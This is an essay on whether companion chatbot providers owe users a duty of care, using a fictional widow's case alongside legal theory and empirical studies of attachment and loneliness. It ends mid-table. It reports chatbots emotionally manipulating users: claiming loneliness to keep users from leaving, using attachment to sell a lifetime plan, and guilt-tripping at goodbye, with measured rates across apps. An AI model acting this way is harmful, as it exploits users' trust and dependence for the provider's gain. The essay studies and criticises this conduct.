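# Duties of care grounded in users' perceived relationships with companion chatbots

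## Companion chatbots and the kinds of duty the law recognises

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use as a continuing friend, partner or confidant. Companies design some chatbots for this role, and users adopt others for it. The company that offers the chatbot to the public is its provider. Many users feel they are in a relationship with their chatbot, and some lawyers, ethicists and legislators argue that this gives the provider duties towards them, regardless of the chatbot's nature.

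A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The model alone has no settled character and carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so developers add both character and memory. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes the result as an agent for sustained social interaction, usually with a persistent persona, or stable character. Developers create the persona by retraining the model or writing a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message. For memory, the software stores personal details and feeds them into later conversations. The chatbot's messages express affection. Many apps add a customisable avatar, and some add a voice or romantic and sexual role-play.

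Some companion chatbots also message users first. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, traced how this works in the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four ordinary assistants. The mechanism was much the same in both groups. A timer activates the model while the user is away, and the model may then revise its notes or send a message. The assistants used this to keep tasks moving. The companions more often stored the model's own guesses about the user and the relationship, generated an account of how the character had spent the user's absence, and sent messages for no reason beyond the relationship. The sample excluded commercial systems whose code outsiders cannot inspect, so it provides no direct evidence about Replika's settings. It does show that an unprompted affectionate message can originate in a setting that somebody chose, which is relevant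 to what a provider should have done differently.

### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Replika and Character.AI are the best-known apps designed for companionship. According to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026), Replika dates from 2017 and had over 30 million users by August 2024. Its users name their character, shape its avatar and choose its role, such as friend or romantic partner. The makers of such apps openly advertise them as companions. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American campaign group Public Citizen, quotes the phrase "The AI companion who cares" from Replika's website and an earlier Character.AI slogan, "AI that feels alive".

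Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026, and warned users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no buyer came forward to run it. On December 2, the company named the winning bidder in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) and said that the platform would continue under new ownership. For the seven weeks in between, users had no assurance that their characters would remain available.

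Users can also make a companion out of a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They give it a persona, supply it with memories and keep the relationship going themselves. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users, half of them on ChatGPT and half on Replika, and interviewed 30. They found that some people used Replika as a writing assistant and some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. In earlier studies that they review, around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, and about a tenth of Replika users turned to it for practical problems.

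Findings like these have persuaded some policy researchers to drop the distinction. Linthicum (2026) calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category" in *AI Companions*, the report of a Stanford workshop. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) reaches the same view, on the ground that the risks come from the underlying technology and design features, which both kinds of product share.

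That is a sensible account of risk but a less convincing account of responsibility. A company that advertises a companion who cares has invited the attachment, while a company that sells a homework and coding tool can at least argue that it did not. That argument weakens with time. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily brought it back, as Manoli and colleagues recount. After that, OpenAI could hardly claim to be unaware that users were attached.

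Estimates of how many people have a companion chatbot depend heavily on the definition. The broadest recent American figure comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center ran in May 2026. It classed 27% of adult internet users in the United States as "AI companion users", meaning anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Narrower questions give smaller groups. Of the companion users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, or about one adult internet user in twelve. Some 20% had used a chatbot when they felt lonely and 9% for romantic chat. ChatGPT was the most widely used chatbot, at 83%, compared with 8% for Character.AI.

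Younger people report more companion use. Gallup surveyed over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Most of these users did not rate the experience very highly, and in most countries the most common rating was medium.

Dedicated apps have fewer users, but those users spend a long time on them. Character.AI's chief executive told the bankruptcy court in a sworn declaration that the app had about 12 million active users a month, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it, more time than many people give to any one friend. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, notes that the declaration does not make clear whether this average dates from before or after October 2025, when the company began restricting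 open-ended chats for users under 18.

### Duties that leave the machine's status alone

A legal duty exists between parties who can sue and be sued. The user and the provider, as a company, are both such parties, and the chatbot need not be one. A court can therefore decide what the provider owes the user without deciding whether the chatbot has personhood, the status of a being with rights or interests of its own.

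A legal duty can protect someone's attachment without a court deciding whether the object of that attachment has interests. Courts in many American states already let relatives recover money for their distress when a funeral home carelessly mishandles a body. The judge does not have to find that the dead have interests. It is enough that the funeral home took on work that would predictably hurt the living if done badly. The comparison with chatbots is loose, because the dead person was undoubtedly once a person.

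The perceived relationship that matters here is the user's experience of being in a relationship with the chatbot. She can have this experience while clearly understanding that the chatbot is software. Fraser and colleagues, reviewing the psychological research, conclude that users typically know they are not dealing with a real person and find the exchanges meaningful anyway. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. These users had set the timers for the messages themselves and still experienced the messages as the agent's own choice. One respondent in the Elon survey observed that AI does not care about its users, but added that "it is good at making me feel like it does". So a provider cannot settle the matter by showing that the user was never fooled. Whether her feelings should count in law depends on which kind of duty she relies on.

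A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to someone. Drivers owe it to pedestrians, and manufacturers owe it to the people who use their products. A company that takes reasonable care may still pursue its own interests, for example by charging whatever its customers will pay and making its product as appealing as it can.

Someone who owes a duty of loyalty must put the other person's interests before their own within the scope of the relationship. Trustees owe this duty to their beneficiaries and lawyers owe it to their clients, and people in such positions are called fiduciaries. Suppose a trustee invests the trust's money in a fund that secretly pays the trustee a commission. The trustee has broken the duty, even if the fund does well and the trustee researched it carefully, and will normally have to hand over the commission.

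A statutory duty exists because a legislature enacted it, and the statute's wording determines how far the duty goes and who can enforce it. The duty may be as narrow as displaying a notice. Sometimes only a public official can enforce it, and sometimes the legislature adds a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue. California and New York both introduced rules for companion chatbots in 2025. A legislature can also enact a general duty of care, and Fraser and colleagues want one for companion chatbot providers. The phrase "duty of care" therefore appears in two debates, one about what judges should recognise in existing law and the other about what legislators should add to it.

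Users also have a contract with the provider, usually terms of service that few of them read. The duties just described can bind the provider even if the contract doesn't mention them, although a well-drafted term can sometimes narrow them.

The usual way to enforce a duty of care is a claim in negligence, and the person suing has to prove four elements:

1. Duty. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care in the first place. In American courts the judge decides this, and a claim can end here before any jury hears the facts.
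2. Breach. The defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have taken in its position.
3. Causation. The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was the kind of harm that made the conduct careless to begin with.
4. Damage. The claimant suffered a loss of a type for which courts award money. Bodily injury qualifies. Courts are much more reluctant to compensate distress without physical injury, or a purely financial loss.

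A claimant in negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and the claim fails if any one is missing. Public argument about companion chatbots tends to concentrate on breach, or how badly a company behaved, but real cases are often decided on the other three elements.

### Ana's case

An invented case about Ana and the company she deals with, both fictional, lets us compare these ideas on one set of facts.

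Ana, a 58-year-old widow, pays $20 a month for a companion chatbot and talks with it for two hours a day. She knows it is software. When she says goodbye, it replies that it will be lonely. It urges her to buy a $300 lifetime plan so that they "never lose each other", and she buys it. Six months later the company replaces the underlying model, and the chatbot's persona is no longer recognisable.

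Most of Ana's case has a counterpart in the real market. Character.AI users averaged two hours a day. In the Elon survey, 17% of internet users aged 50 to 64 counted as companion users, under half the rate among people in their thirties and forties, so Ana is in a minority for her age but not a rare case. Researchers have documented conversational designs that discourage users from leaving, and users mourned the change of model in the GPT-4o episode. Ana is less typical because she pays. Rijo notes that Character.AI had about 139,000 paying subscribers in December 2024, out of a user base in the millions, and by August 2026 advertising brought in nearly half of its revenue. Her payments give her something definite to ask for. The $300 would have covered fifteen months at the old rate, but she got six months, worth $120, with the companion she thought she was paying to keep.

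The incidents that drew regulators' attention to companion chatbots were far worse than Ana's. They include the deaths of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 and had been in a sustained romantic exchange with a Character.AI chatbot, and of Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT extensively while in acute distress. Ana is an adult with no physical injury or diagnosed illness, and she has lost some money and a companion she valued. Her lawyers would have a harder time than the lawyers in those cases. But when a child has died, a court has strong reasons to find a duty whatever it thinks about relationships with software. Little except the perceived relationship distinguishes Ana from any other disappointed subscriber, so a duty that protects her has to rest mostly on that relationship.

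An employee may have scripted the line about never losing each other, or the model may have produced it, either after a general instruction to promote the lifetime plan or with no instruction about sales at all. Ana cannot tell which from the conversation, so her lawyers would want to see the system prompt.

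## The argument from the relationship instead of the machine's nature

Whoever or whatever wrote the line about never losing each other, the company's product delivered it and the company took the $300. An argument for a duty can start from there and leave open what, if anything, goes on inside the chatbot:

1. The provider designs and sells the chatbot so that users become attached to it.
2. Attachment makes users reliant on the chatbot and open to harm through it.
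3. Whoever knowingly cultivates another person's reliance and profits from it owes that person care.

The provider therefore owes its users care, whether or not the chatbot is conscious. The same argument would apply to a telephone psychic or a paid pen-pal service.

Researchers can check the claims about design and reliance, but the claim that cultivating reliance creates a duty is a moral one and needs a separate defence. Even if that claim is sound, a court may agree that a company behaved badly and still find that it had no legal duty. The argument also supports only a duty of care, not a duty of loyalty.

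### Why reliance might create a duty

Most people think they owe more to family, friends and anyone they have made a promise to than to strangers. Philosophers call these extra duties special obligations. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), traced them all to the fact that some people are particularly exposed to what we do. The philosophy blog post *The Vulnerability Principle* describes his view that we acquire special responsibilities to protect other people's interests to the extent that those people are specially vulnerable to or dependent on our choices.

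Goodin thinks that when we call someone vulnerable, we must specify to what and to whom. Ana is vulnerable to a sales message in the voice of a companion she trusts, and to the loss of that companion. Both depend on the company. A neighbour could help with her loneliness but cannot change the system prompt. For Goodin, a duty falls on a particular party because that party is specially able to help. He also counts harm from neglect, so his principle covers a company that ignores a known fault as well as one that plans to exploit its users. He does not confine the principle to private life. According to a companion post, *Promises and Contracts*, he finds the same concern in the law's treatment of businesses, which must protect certain interests of their customers even where no contract mentions them.

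Goodin's principle is broader than the premise it is supposed to support, because it does not require anyone to have cultivated the reliance or made money from it. Suppose a provider goes bankrupt and no buyer comes forward. The people winding the platform down would control its users' companions without having encouraged any attachment to them. They would still owe those users something under Goodin's principle, but not under the narrower premise.

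The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* distinguishes being well placed to carry out a general duty from having a special one. If I know that someone has poisoned the drink of the stranger next to me at a bar, I must warn her, but so must anyone else who knows. My seat only puts me in a position to do it. If I make a promise, however, my having made it is part of the reason I owe anything. On Goodin's account, the provider looks like the person at the bar, who happens to be well placed to help. The premise about cultivated reliance makes the provider's own past conduct part of the reason for its duty, as with a promise.

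DiPaola and Calo support that second picture in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*. They start from the moral commitments that it is wrong to take advantage of vulnerable people and wrong to make people vulnerable in order to do so. One example, taken from the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog, is a robot vacuum cleaner that acts sad to sell its owner a software upgrade. More or less the same thing happened to Ana, with a companion instead of a vacuum cleaner and a lifetime plan instead of an upgrade. DiPaola and Calo also describe how Replika charged for closeness. When they wrote, a subscription of about $60 a year added voice calls and selfies, and users could buy clothes and personality traits for their character. Such revenue depends on the user staying emotionally involved.

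Ana may not count as vulnerable in law, because she is a competent adult with no diagnosis. DiPaola and Calo observe that the law usually treats vulnerability as a status that a person either has or lacks, such as being a child. They prefer the bioethicist Florence Luna's description of it as "a layer and not a label", something that circumstances can add to anyone. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority acted against Replika, largely to protect minors. The company responded by ending erotic conversation for all users, and those devastated by the change included adults whom nobody had classed as vulnerable.

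The legal theorist Martha Fineman argues in *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (2017) that vulnerability is universal and constant, though it takes different forms in different people, and she criticises legal theory for assuming a self-sufficient individual. This answers the objection that Ana is an adult and should look after herself. But if everybody is always vulnerable, vulnerability alone cannot explain why this company owes this customer anything. Fineman explains in *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) that she is interested in the institutions through which a society manages its members' shared vulnerability. Her theory therefore supports legislation more readily than a court ruling in Ana's favour.

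Care ethics, the school of moral philosophy that starts from relationships of dependence, fills part of that gap. *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes Virginia Held, one of the school's leading figures, on relationships that people did not choose and in which one side has more power, such as those between parents and children. Held thinks these relationships matter morally even though nobody entered them as a free and equal party. That suits Ana's case, since she and the company have never bargained over anything except the price. Care ethics is less helpful in working out what the company owes her. A parent's care involves attention to a particular child. A company with millions of users can build safeguards and answer complaints, but expecting more from it may mean taking the phrase "the AI companion who cares" too literally.

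### Singers, barkeepers and novelists

In Ana's case, the company invited the attachment, could know about it, controlled the companion and made money from it. Other cases have only some of these features, which makes it possible to ask how much each contributes to the duty.

| Case | Invites attachment | Knows of this person's reliance | Controls what the person receives | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
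| Singer with a devoted fan | Yes | Rarely | Very little | Yes |
| Barkeeper with a lonely regular | Mildly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Novelist whose book ruins a reader | Yes | No | Not after publication | Yes |
| Provider of a plain assistant that a user makes into a companion | No | Can find out | Yes | Often |
| Ana's provider | Yes | Can find out | Yes | Yes |

A singer invites devotion and earns her living from it, yet few people think she owes each fan a duty of care. She sings the same songs to everyone and doesn't know which listeners have stopped seeing friends. Now suppose that her agency sells private messages in her voice, and that a fan who tries to cancel receives one saying the singer will be lonely without her. Most people would judge this much more harshly, although the singer was already inviting attachment and profiting from it. The difference is that the agency now knows what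 an individual fan is doing and can choose what to send that fan in reply.

The barkeeper is a more awkward comparison, because every feature is present to some degree. DiPaola and Calo imagine a man who turns to alcohol after a trauma and is often open to exploitation, though he belongs to no group that the law protects. Suppose he drinks every night at the same bar, where the barkeeper knows his name and is kind to him partly because kindness is good for business. The barkeeper surely owes him something. He should stop serving the man at some point and should not exploit his loneliness to sell him more drinks. But the barkeeper need not supervise the man's friendships, and he may retire. A duty of this kind can therefore exist and still demand rather little, which should temper Ana's expectations of it.

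Two differences might make the provider's duty heavier than the barkeeper's. A bar closes at night, while a chatbot can be available at all hours. The barkeeper may also be truly fond of his regular, in which case the man is getting some of what he thinks he is getting.

The comparison with a novelist matters because companies can present a chatbot as a form of fiction. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, accept that chatbots resemble fiction but argue that this does not excuse the companies. Their title refers to Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself. After it was published, people reported a rise in suicides among young men. The paper starts from Kendall Walton's theory that readers engage with fiction as children do with games of make-believe. A reader can grieve for a character without believing that he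 exists. A chatbot's user can do the same, but she also helps write the story.

This explains how Ana can know that her companion is software and still be moved by it without being deluded. It also shows why the sales message is odd compared with a novel. Within the make-believe, it is true that the companion will be lonely, but the message uses that loneliness to sell Ana a lifetime plan that is outside the make-believe and costs $300 in real money.

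### Control after release

Under Voinea and colleagues' deliberately modest test, a person is morally responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce the risk. Goethe could foresee little about how strangers would read his book, and once it was out he could change it only by publishing a revised edition. Developers of online games can do more, because they watch for patterns of harmful play and issue updates.

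A chatbot company can do even more, because it can monitor individual conversations as they happen and change the system's behaviour within days. It can predict that some users will become dependent, though not which ones. Voinea and colleagues therefore reject the idea that companies are less responsible because users write half of the conversation. The company has less control over the words than a novelist does, but it keeps its control for as long as the service runs.

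They also criticize how companion chatbots are designed. A novel has chapters and a last page, while a companion's messages arrive at any hour in a window that looks like a chat with a friend, and may include lines such as "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday". They call this "leaky" fiction and presume that companies design it this way for commercial reasons. If a company has made it harder for users to keep the story separate from their lives, it can hardly blame them for mixing the two.

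This is a persuasive account of why a provider differs from a publisher, but it has a drawback that Voinea and colleagues do not weigh at length. The monitoring that makes harm foreseeable requires a person or program to go through users' most private conversations. They concede that automated tools struggle with sarcasm and context, so the company would intrude on many users to help some and would misjudge others. A company might also prefer not to monitor, so that it is responsible for less. Their test accounts for this because it covers what a prudent company could have foreseen, not only what this one noticed.

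The argument is also weaker for developers who publish companion software for other people to run on their own computers, because they cannot monitor or correct it afterwards. Their position is closer to that of a novelist like Goethe than to that of the company behind Replika, however affectionate the default persona may be.

### The assistant that nobody sold as a friend

One father whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed began by asking ChatGPT general medical questions after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and eventually came to confide in it. Another man started confiding in it after he moved to a city where he knew nobody. Neither had been looking for a companion, and OpenAI had not advertised one to them.

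On its face, the argument fails for these users because its claim about design is false. The provider can even say, with some justification, that nobody chose to make the chatbot warm. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, note that a system trained on human language will seem human to some extent whatever its developers intend. Developers also train these systems on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to reward replies that comfort them. Teo and colleagues conclude that it is harder to hold the developer alone responsible for the resulting appearance of empathy.

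They also describe "emergent vulnerability", which develops through use and which nobody could have fully specified beforehand. This is a problem for the argument even where the provider did invite attachment. Ana may have been no more vulnerable than any other customer on the day she subscribed. If the duty depends on the company knowingly cultivating her reliance, someone has to establish when the company knew, which may have been some time after she signed up.

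The maker of a plain assistant may still owe something to users who become attached to it. Suppose the company learns from its own data that thousands of people confide in the assistant every night, then uses their attachment to sell upgrades. It would be a poor defence that the company never set out to create this attachment, because it is now choosing how to treat people it knows rely on the assistant.

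The duty therefore seems to depend mostly on knowledge and control. A company needs knowledge, or at least the means of getting it, to tell what steps to take, and it needs control to take them. These are not quite enough, though. Ana's neighbour may know that she is lonely and be able to visit, but we would not normally say that the neighbour has a duty of care towards her. The company differs because it supplies what she relies on.

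Invitation is not necessary for the duty, but it makes the duty stronger and removes the excuse that the attachment was unexpected. Profit matters least, since we would object just as much if a charity gave lonely people a free companion chatbot that then begged them not to leave. Payment does not seem to create the duty, though it gives a company a motive to exploit attachment and makes it fair for the company to bear the cost of precautions.

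A better version of the moral premise would therefore be that anyone who supplies and controls something another person relies on owes that person care in using that control, if they know or ought to know of the reliance. They would owe more care if they set out to create the reliance. This version covers the father with the sick son, though less strongly than Ana. It also covers the barkeeper, but not most of the singers.

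### Can a one-sided attachment bind anyone?

A man who falls in love with a colleague does not put her under an obligation. If he organises his life around her kindness, that is sad, but it is his own doing, and she may change jobs without consulting him. Critics can similarly argue that Ana became attached to a product, and that the company never agreed to be her friend and probably disclaims any such agreement in its terms of service.

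This objection rests on a general view that people take on special obligations voluntarily, as they do when they make a promise or sign a contract. The blog post *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* identifies this view as the main rival to Goodin's theory. Goodin explains even promises and contracts through vulnerability. On his account, a promise matters because someone now depends on it. John Stuart Mill made a similar observation in 1861, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He thought people suffer few worse hurts than being let down by "that on which they habitually and with full assurance relied". Mill's phrase "that on which" fits a companion chatbot as well as a friend.

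Still, Goodin's reply may prove too much. The man in love is also vulnerable to his colleague's choices, yet most people will continue to think she owes him only ordinary decency.

A better reply is that the company's conduct creates the duty, not Ana's attachment. If the colleague in the story had noticed the man's feelings, encouraged them, and then borrowed money from him, she would have wronged him, even if she never loved him or promised him anything. His attachment would be as one-sided as before, but she would be using it.

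Accepting someone's confidences can also create duties that nobody meant to take on. The philosopher Henry Richardson developed this idea for medical researchers, who sometimes discover that a participant has an illness unrelated to their study. Participants waive some of their privacy to take part. According to the review *Moral Entanglements* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Richardson holds that this waiver gives the researcher obligations beyond those owed to a stranger, because the participant has partly entrusted herself to the researcher. Ana has told her companion about herself for two hours a day, and the company has received and stored what she typed. If that resembles a research participant's waiver, the company took on some responsibility for what it learned, at the very least not to use her grief to time a sales pitch.

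The resemblance has limits. A researcher deals with the participant in person, while possibly no one at the company has read anything Ana wrote. A duty that comes from confidences also covers mainly what they reveal, and is less relevant to whether the company may replace the model.

The objection is partly right, because Ana's feelings, however strong, cannot oblige the company to return them or to run the service for the rest of her life. She can claim at most that the company should handle her reliance with care while it has control over that reliance. Lawyers have looked in several places for rules on what this care involves, and Clare Huntington, a family law scholar, looks to her own field.

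### Duties to the machine

Some philosophers of technology, the best known being Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, also argue from relationships but reach a different conclusion. Feng and colleagues summarise the relational approach as the view that an entity's social standing depends on how people treat it within relationships, not on its inner properties. If that is right, people might owe a robot or a chatbot some consideration before anyone has settled whether it is conscious.

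The relational theory of moral status and the argument about Ana are easy to confuse because both set aside what goes on inside the machine. But the relational theory concerns what people owe to the chatbot, while the argument about Ana concerns what a company owes to her. Suppose that Ana loses her temper and deletes her companion. A follower of Coeckelbergh or Gunkel can ask whether she has wronged it. The question does not arise in the argument for a provider's duty, because that duty protects only Ana.

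Concern for the user can conflict with concern for the chatbot. Care for Ana might require the company to stop the chatbot from claiming to be lonely, but someone who thought the chatbot had moral standing of its own might hesitate to silence it. Teo and colleagues worry that public discussion of AI welfare already encourages users to think that chatbots have needs.

Many users feel that they owe their companions something. A 40-year-old Replika user interviewed by Manoli and colleagues asked, "What are my ethical obligations as a partner in the relationship?" Her answer was to back up their conversations at least once a month, since she had a body and could do things in the world that he could not. A ChatGPT user who doubted that the chatbot was alive said that deleting the app would still feel like "killing it". One woman interviewed by Feng and colleagues worked hard to connect an email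 tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. He used it only a few times, but she did not regret the work.

These feelings are relevant to how users come to harm, although they do not show that anyone owes a chatbot anything, just as a child's worry about a lost teddy bear does not show that the bear is frightened. Teo and colleagues note that chatbots can lead users to look after the chatbot's supposed welfare at the expense of their own. When a service stops being worth the money, a person who feels responsible for a companion finds it harder to leave than one who merely enjoys the service, and a message about loneliness appeals to that sense of responsibility. Ana may have bought the lifetime plan partly for her own comfort and partly to avoid abandoning her companion.

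## Evidence on attachment, dependence and design

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) reproduces a Reddit post by a Replika user who had suddenly begun to worry about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer log in. "I know this is an AI, a program," the user wrote, before explaining that they had not spoken to her for a day and found it hard to face her. Most of the evidence suggests that users like this one are not confused about what they are talking to, so a clear notice from the provider would probably not solve the problem.

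### Attachment without illusion

Manoli and colleagues interviewed people who had used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week for at least a month. These users described deep attachments to the chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience. The researchers call this "bounded personhood", which refers to how users see the chatbot, not to its legal status. The findings show that people can be attached to a chatbot without believing it has these qualities. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers sought out heavy users, partly in online groups devoted to the two products.

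In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) tested a much fuller disclosure than a notice. They built a companion called Day with hidden conversational goals and had 22 adults chat with it for a month. They then showed participants the instructions behind the conversations and the profiles the software had compiled of them. Some participants felt more in control afterwards, while others were disenchanted. A sample of 22 can only be suggestive, but if full disclosure affects people so differently, a one-line reminder is unlikely to protect everybody.

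A much larger collection of accounts concerns teenagers. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, filtered 895,600 Reddit posts by keyword and used a language model to select those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Young users said companions comforted them and helped them explore an identity or rehearse difficult conversations, but also took the place of friends and interfered with schoolwork. Users described guilt, grief or a sense of obligation even when they knew the chatbot was artificial.

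Namvarpour and colleagues trace this to three features of companion chatbots, none of which requires the user to believe anything false. The chatbot responds to what the user has just written, refers back to earlier conversations, and has a recognisable character.

The researchers' collection of posts cannot show how common these experiences are, because the keyword filter favoured posts that combined attachment with distress, and the model that extracted the quotations was told to prioritise dependence. Nobody verified the posters' ages. Still, a provider could be expected to notice thousands of similar complaints in public forums.

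### Relief from loneliness

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group talked to a chatbot that posed as a human. Participants rated their loneliness immediately before and after. The average score fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who knew they were talking to a chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier.

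So people did not have to believe the chatbot was human to feel better. The drop was somewhat larger among those who did believe it, but they made up only 37% of their condition, and the researchers excluded the rest from the analysis.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Of the 601 people recruited, 305 failed comprehension checks, most of them apparently because of a confusing question, although the results held when the researchers included them. After exclusions, the chatbot and human groups had only about 50 members each, too few to establish that a chatbot is as good as a person. The human companion was a stranger the researchers had recruited online, which is a fairly easy standard for the chatbot to match.

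In a second experiment, participants talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, which consistently reduced their loneliness. A later experiment suggested that the relief came largely from feeling heard. Anyone deciding what precautions a provider should take should account for these benefits, because a rule that made every companion cold and formal could take away the feeling of being heard.

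### Does longer use make people lonelier?

Relief straight after a conversation is weak evidence of what happens over months. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

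Replika also did not prove especially hard to give up. In a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using it after the study, compared with 62% of the group that played games.

Guingrich and Graziano nevertheless see possible cause for concern in who was affected. Participants who wanted company more at the start were more inclined to anthropomorphise the chatbot, or attribute human qualities to it. Those who did so reported that the chatbot had more effect on their relationships with family and friends, but they mostly described that effect as helpful. A separate measure of social health showed no link with anthropomorphism. The researchers did not control how human the chatbot seemed to each person, so this part of the trial shows only a correlation.

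The participants were paid to chat with Replika and had not sought out a companion. A trial of this size could also miss a modest average effect, or a severe effect on a few people.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The team asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which covered distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot.

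On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were having a lonely month may have talked to ChatGPT more.

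The randomised comparisons gave less expected results. For a given amount of use, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. Among heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence. These results need some caution because voice users talked for longer, and adjusting for time spent talking, which the experiment itself affected, can distort the comparison. Still, they are evidence against assuming that only emotional conversation creates dependence, or that a plain assistant is safe because its users mostly ask it for advice.

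Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Ana's two hours are more than four times the heaviest user's average, so applying the results to her involves a lot of guesswork.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being, but this does not establish which came first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, calls the evidence on companions mixed and finds no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem.

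### Turning the warmth up and down

A provider's duty depends more on whether its own choices make things worse for users than on whether chatbots in general make people lonely. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of one such choice directly by varying how strongly a chatbot's behaviour encouraged a relationship with the user.

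They first identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulating emotion, claiming to have lived experience and showing a personal interest in the user. Adding this pattern, called a steering vector, while the model was writing made its replies warmer, and subtracting it made them more formal. The researchers controlled the strength with a multiplier. They then assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths for four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday.

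Participants who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended than those whose versions avoided a relationship, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Their desire for future AI companionship was also nearly 6 points higher. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. After the month, these versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

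Users' attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and dropped when the chatbot became effusive. The researchers estimated that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level.

Kirk and colleagues counted participants as showing signs of dependence if they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About 23% did. The relationship-seeking versions produced roughly one extra case for every 23 people, compared with the versions that avoided a relationship, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters instead of politics. This pattern in people's ratings is well short of a diagnosis, and the trial did not show anyone neglecting work or family.

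Two details are especially relevant to Ana. The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. And after a month with the warmer versions, participants were more likely to believe AI is conscious, by about 5 points, although most still did not believe it. A single conversation had no such effect. A provider that relies on users knowing the chatbot is software may therefore be weakening that knowledge through the chatbot's design.

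### What apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how commercial apps behave when users leave. Depending on the service, between 11% and 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. Apps therefore often receive a clear signal that a user wants to go.

The researchers tested six popular apps by having another language model play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 13.5% at Chai, 26.5% at Character.AI, 31% at Replika and 59% at PolyBuzz, with Chai the lowest of the five and PolyBuzz the highest. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish,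 gave no manipulative replies.

Ana's companion said it would be lonely. About a fifth of the manipulative replies, or roughly 8% of all replies from the five apps, similarly suggested that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot. It was more common to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

The researchers measured the effect by having 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six scripted replies and could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

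| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
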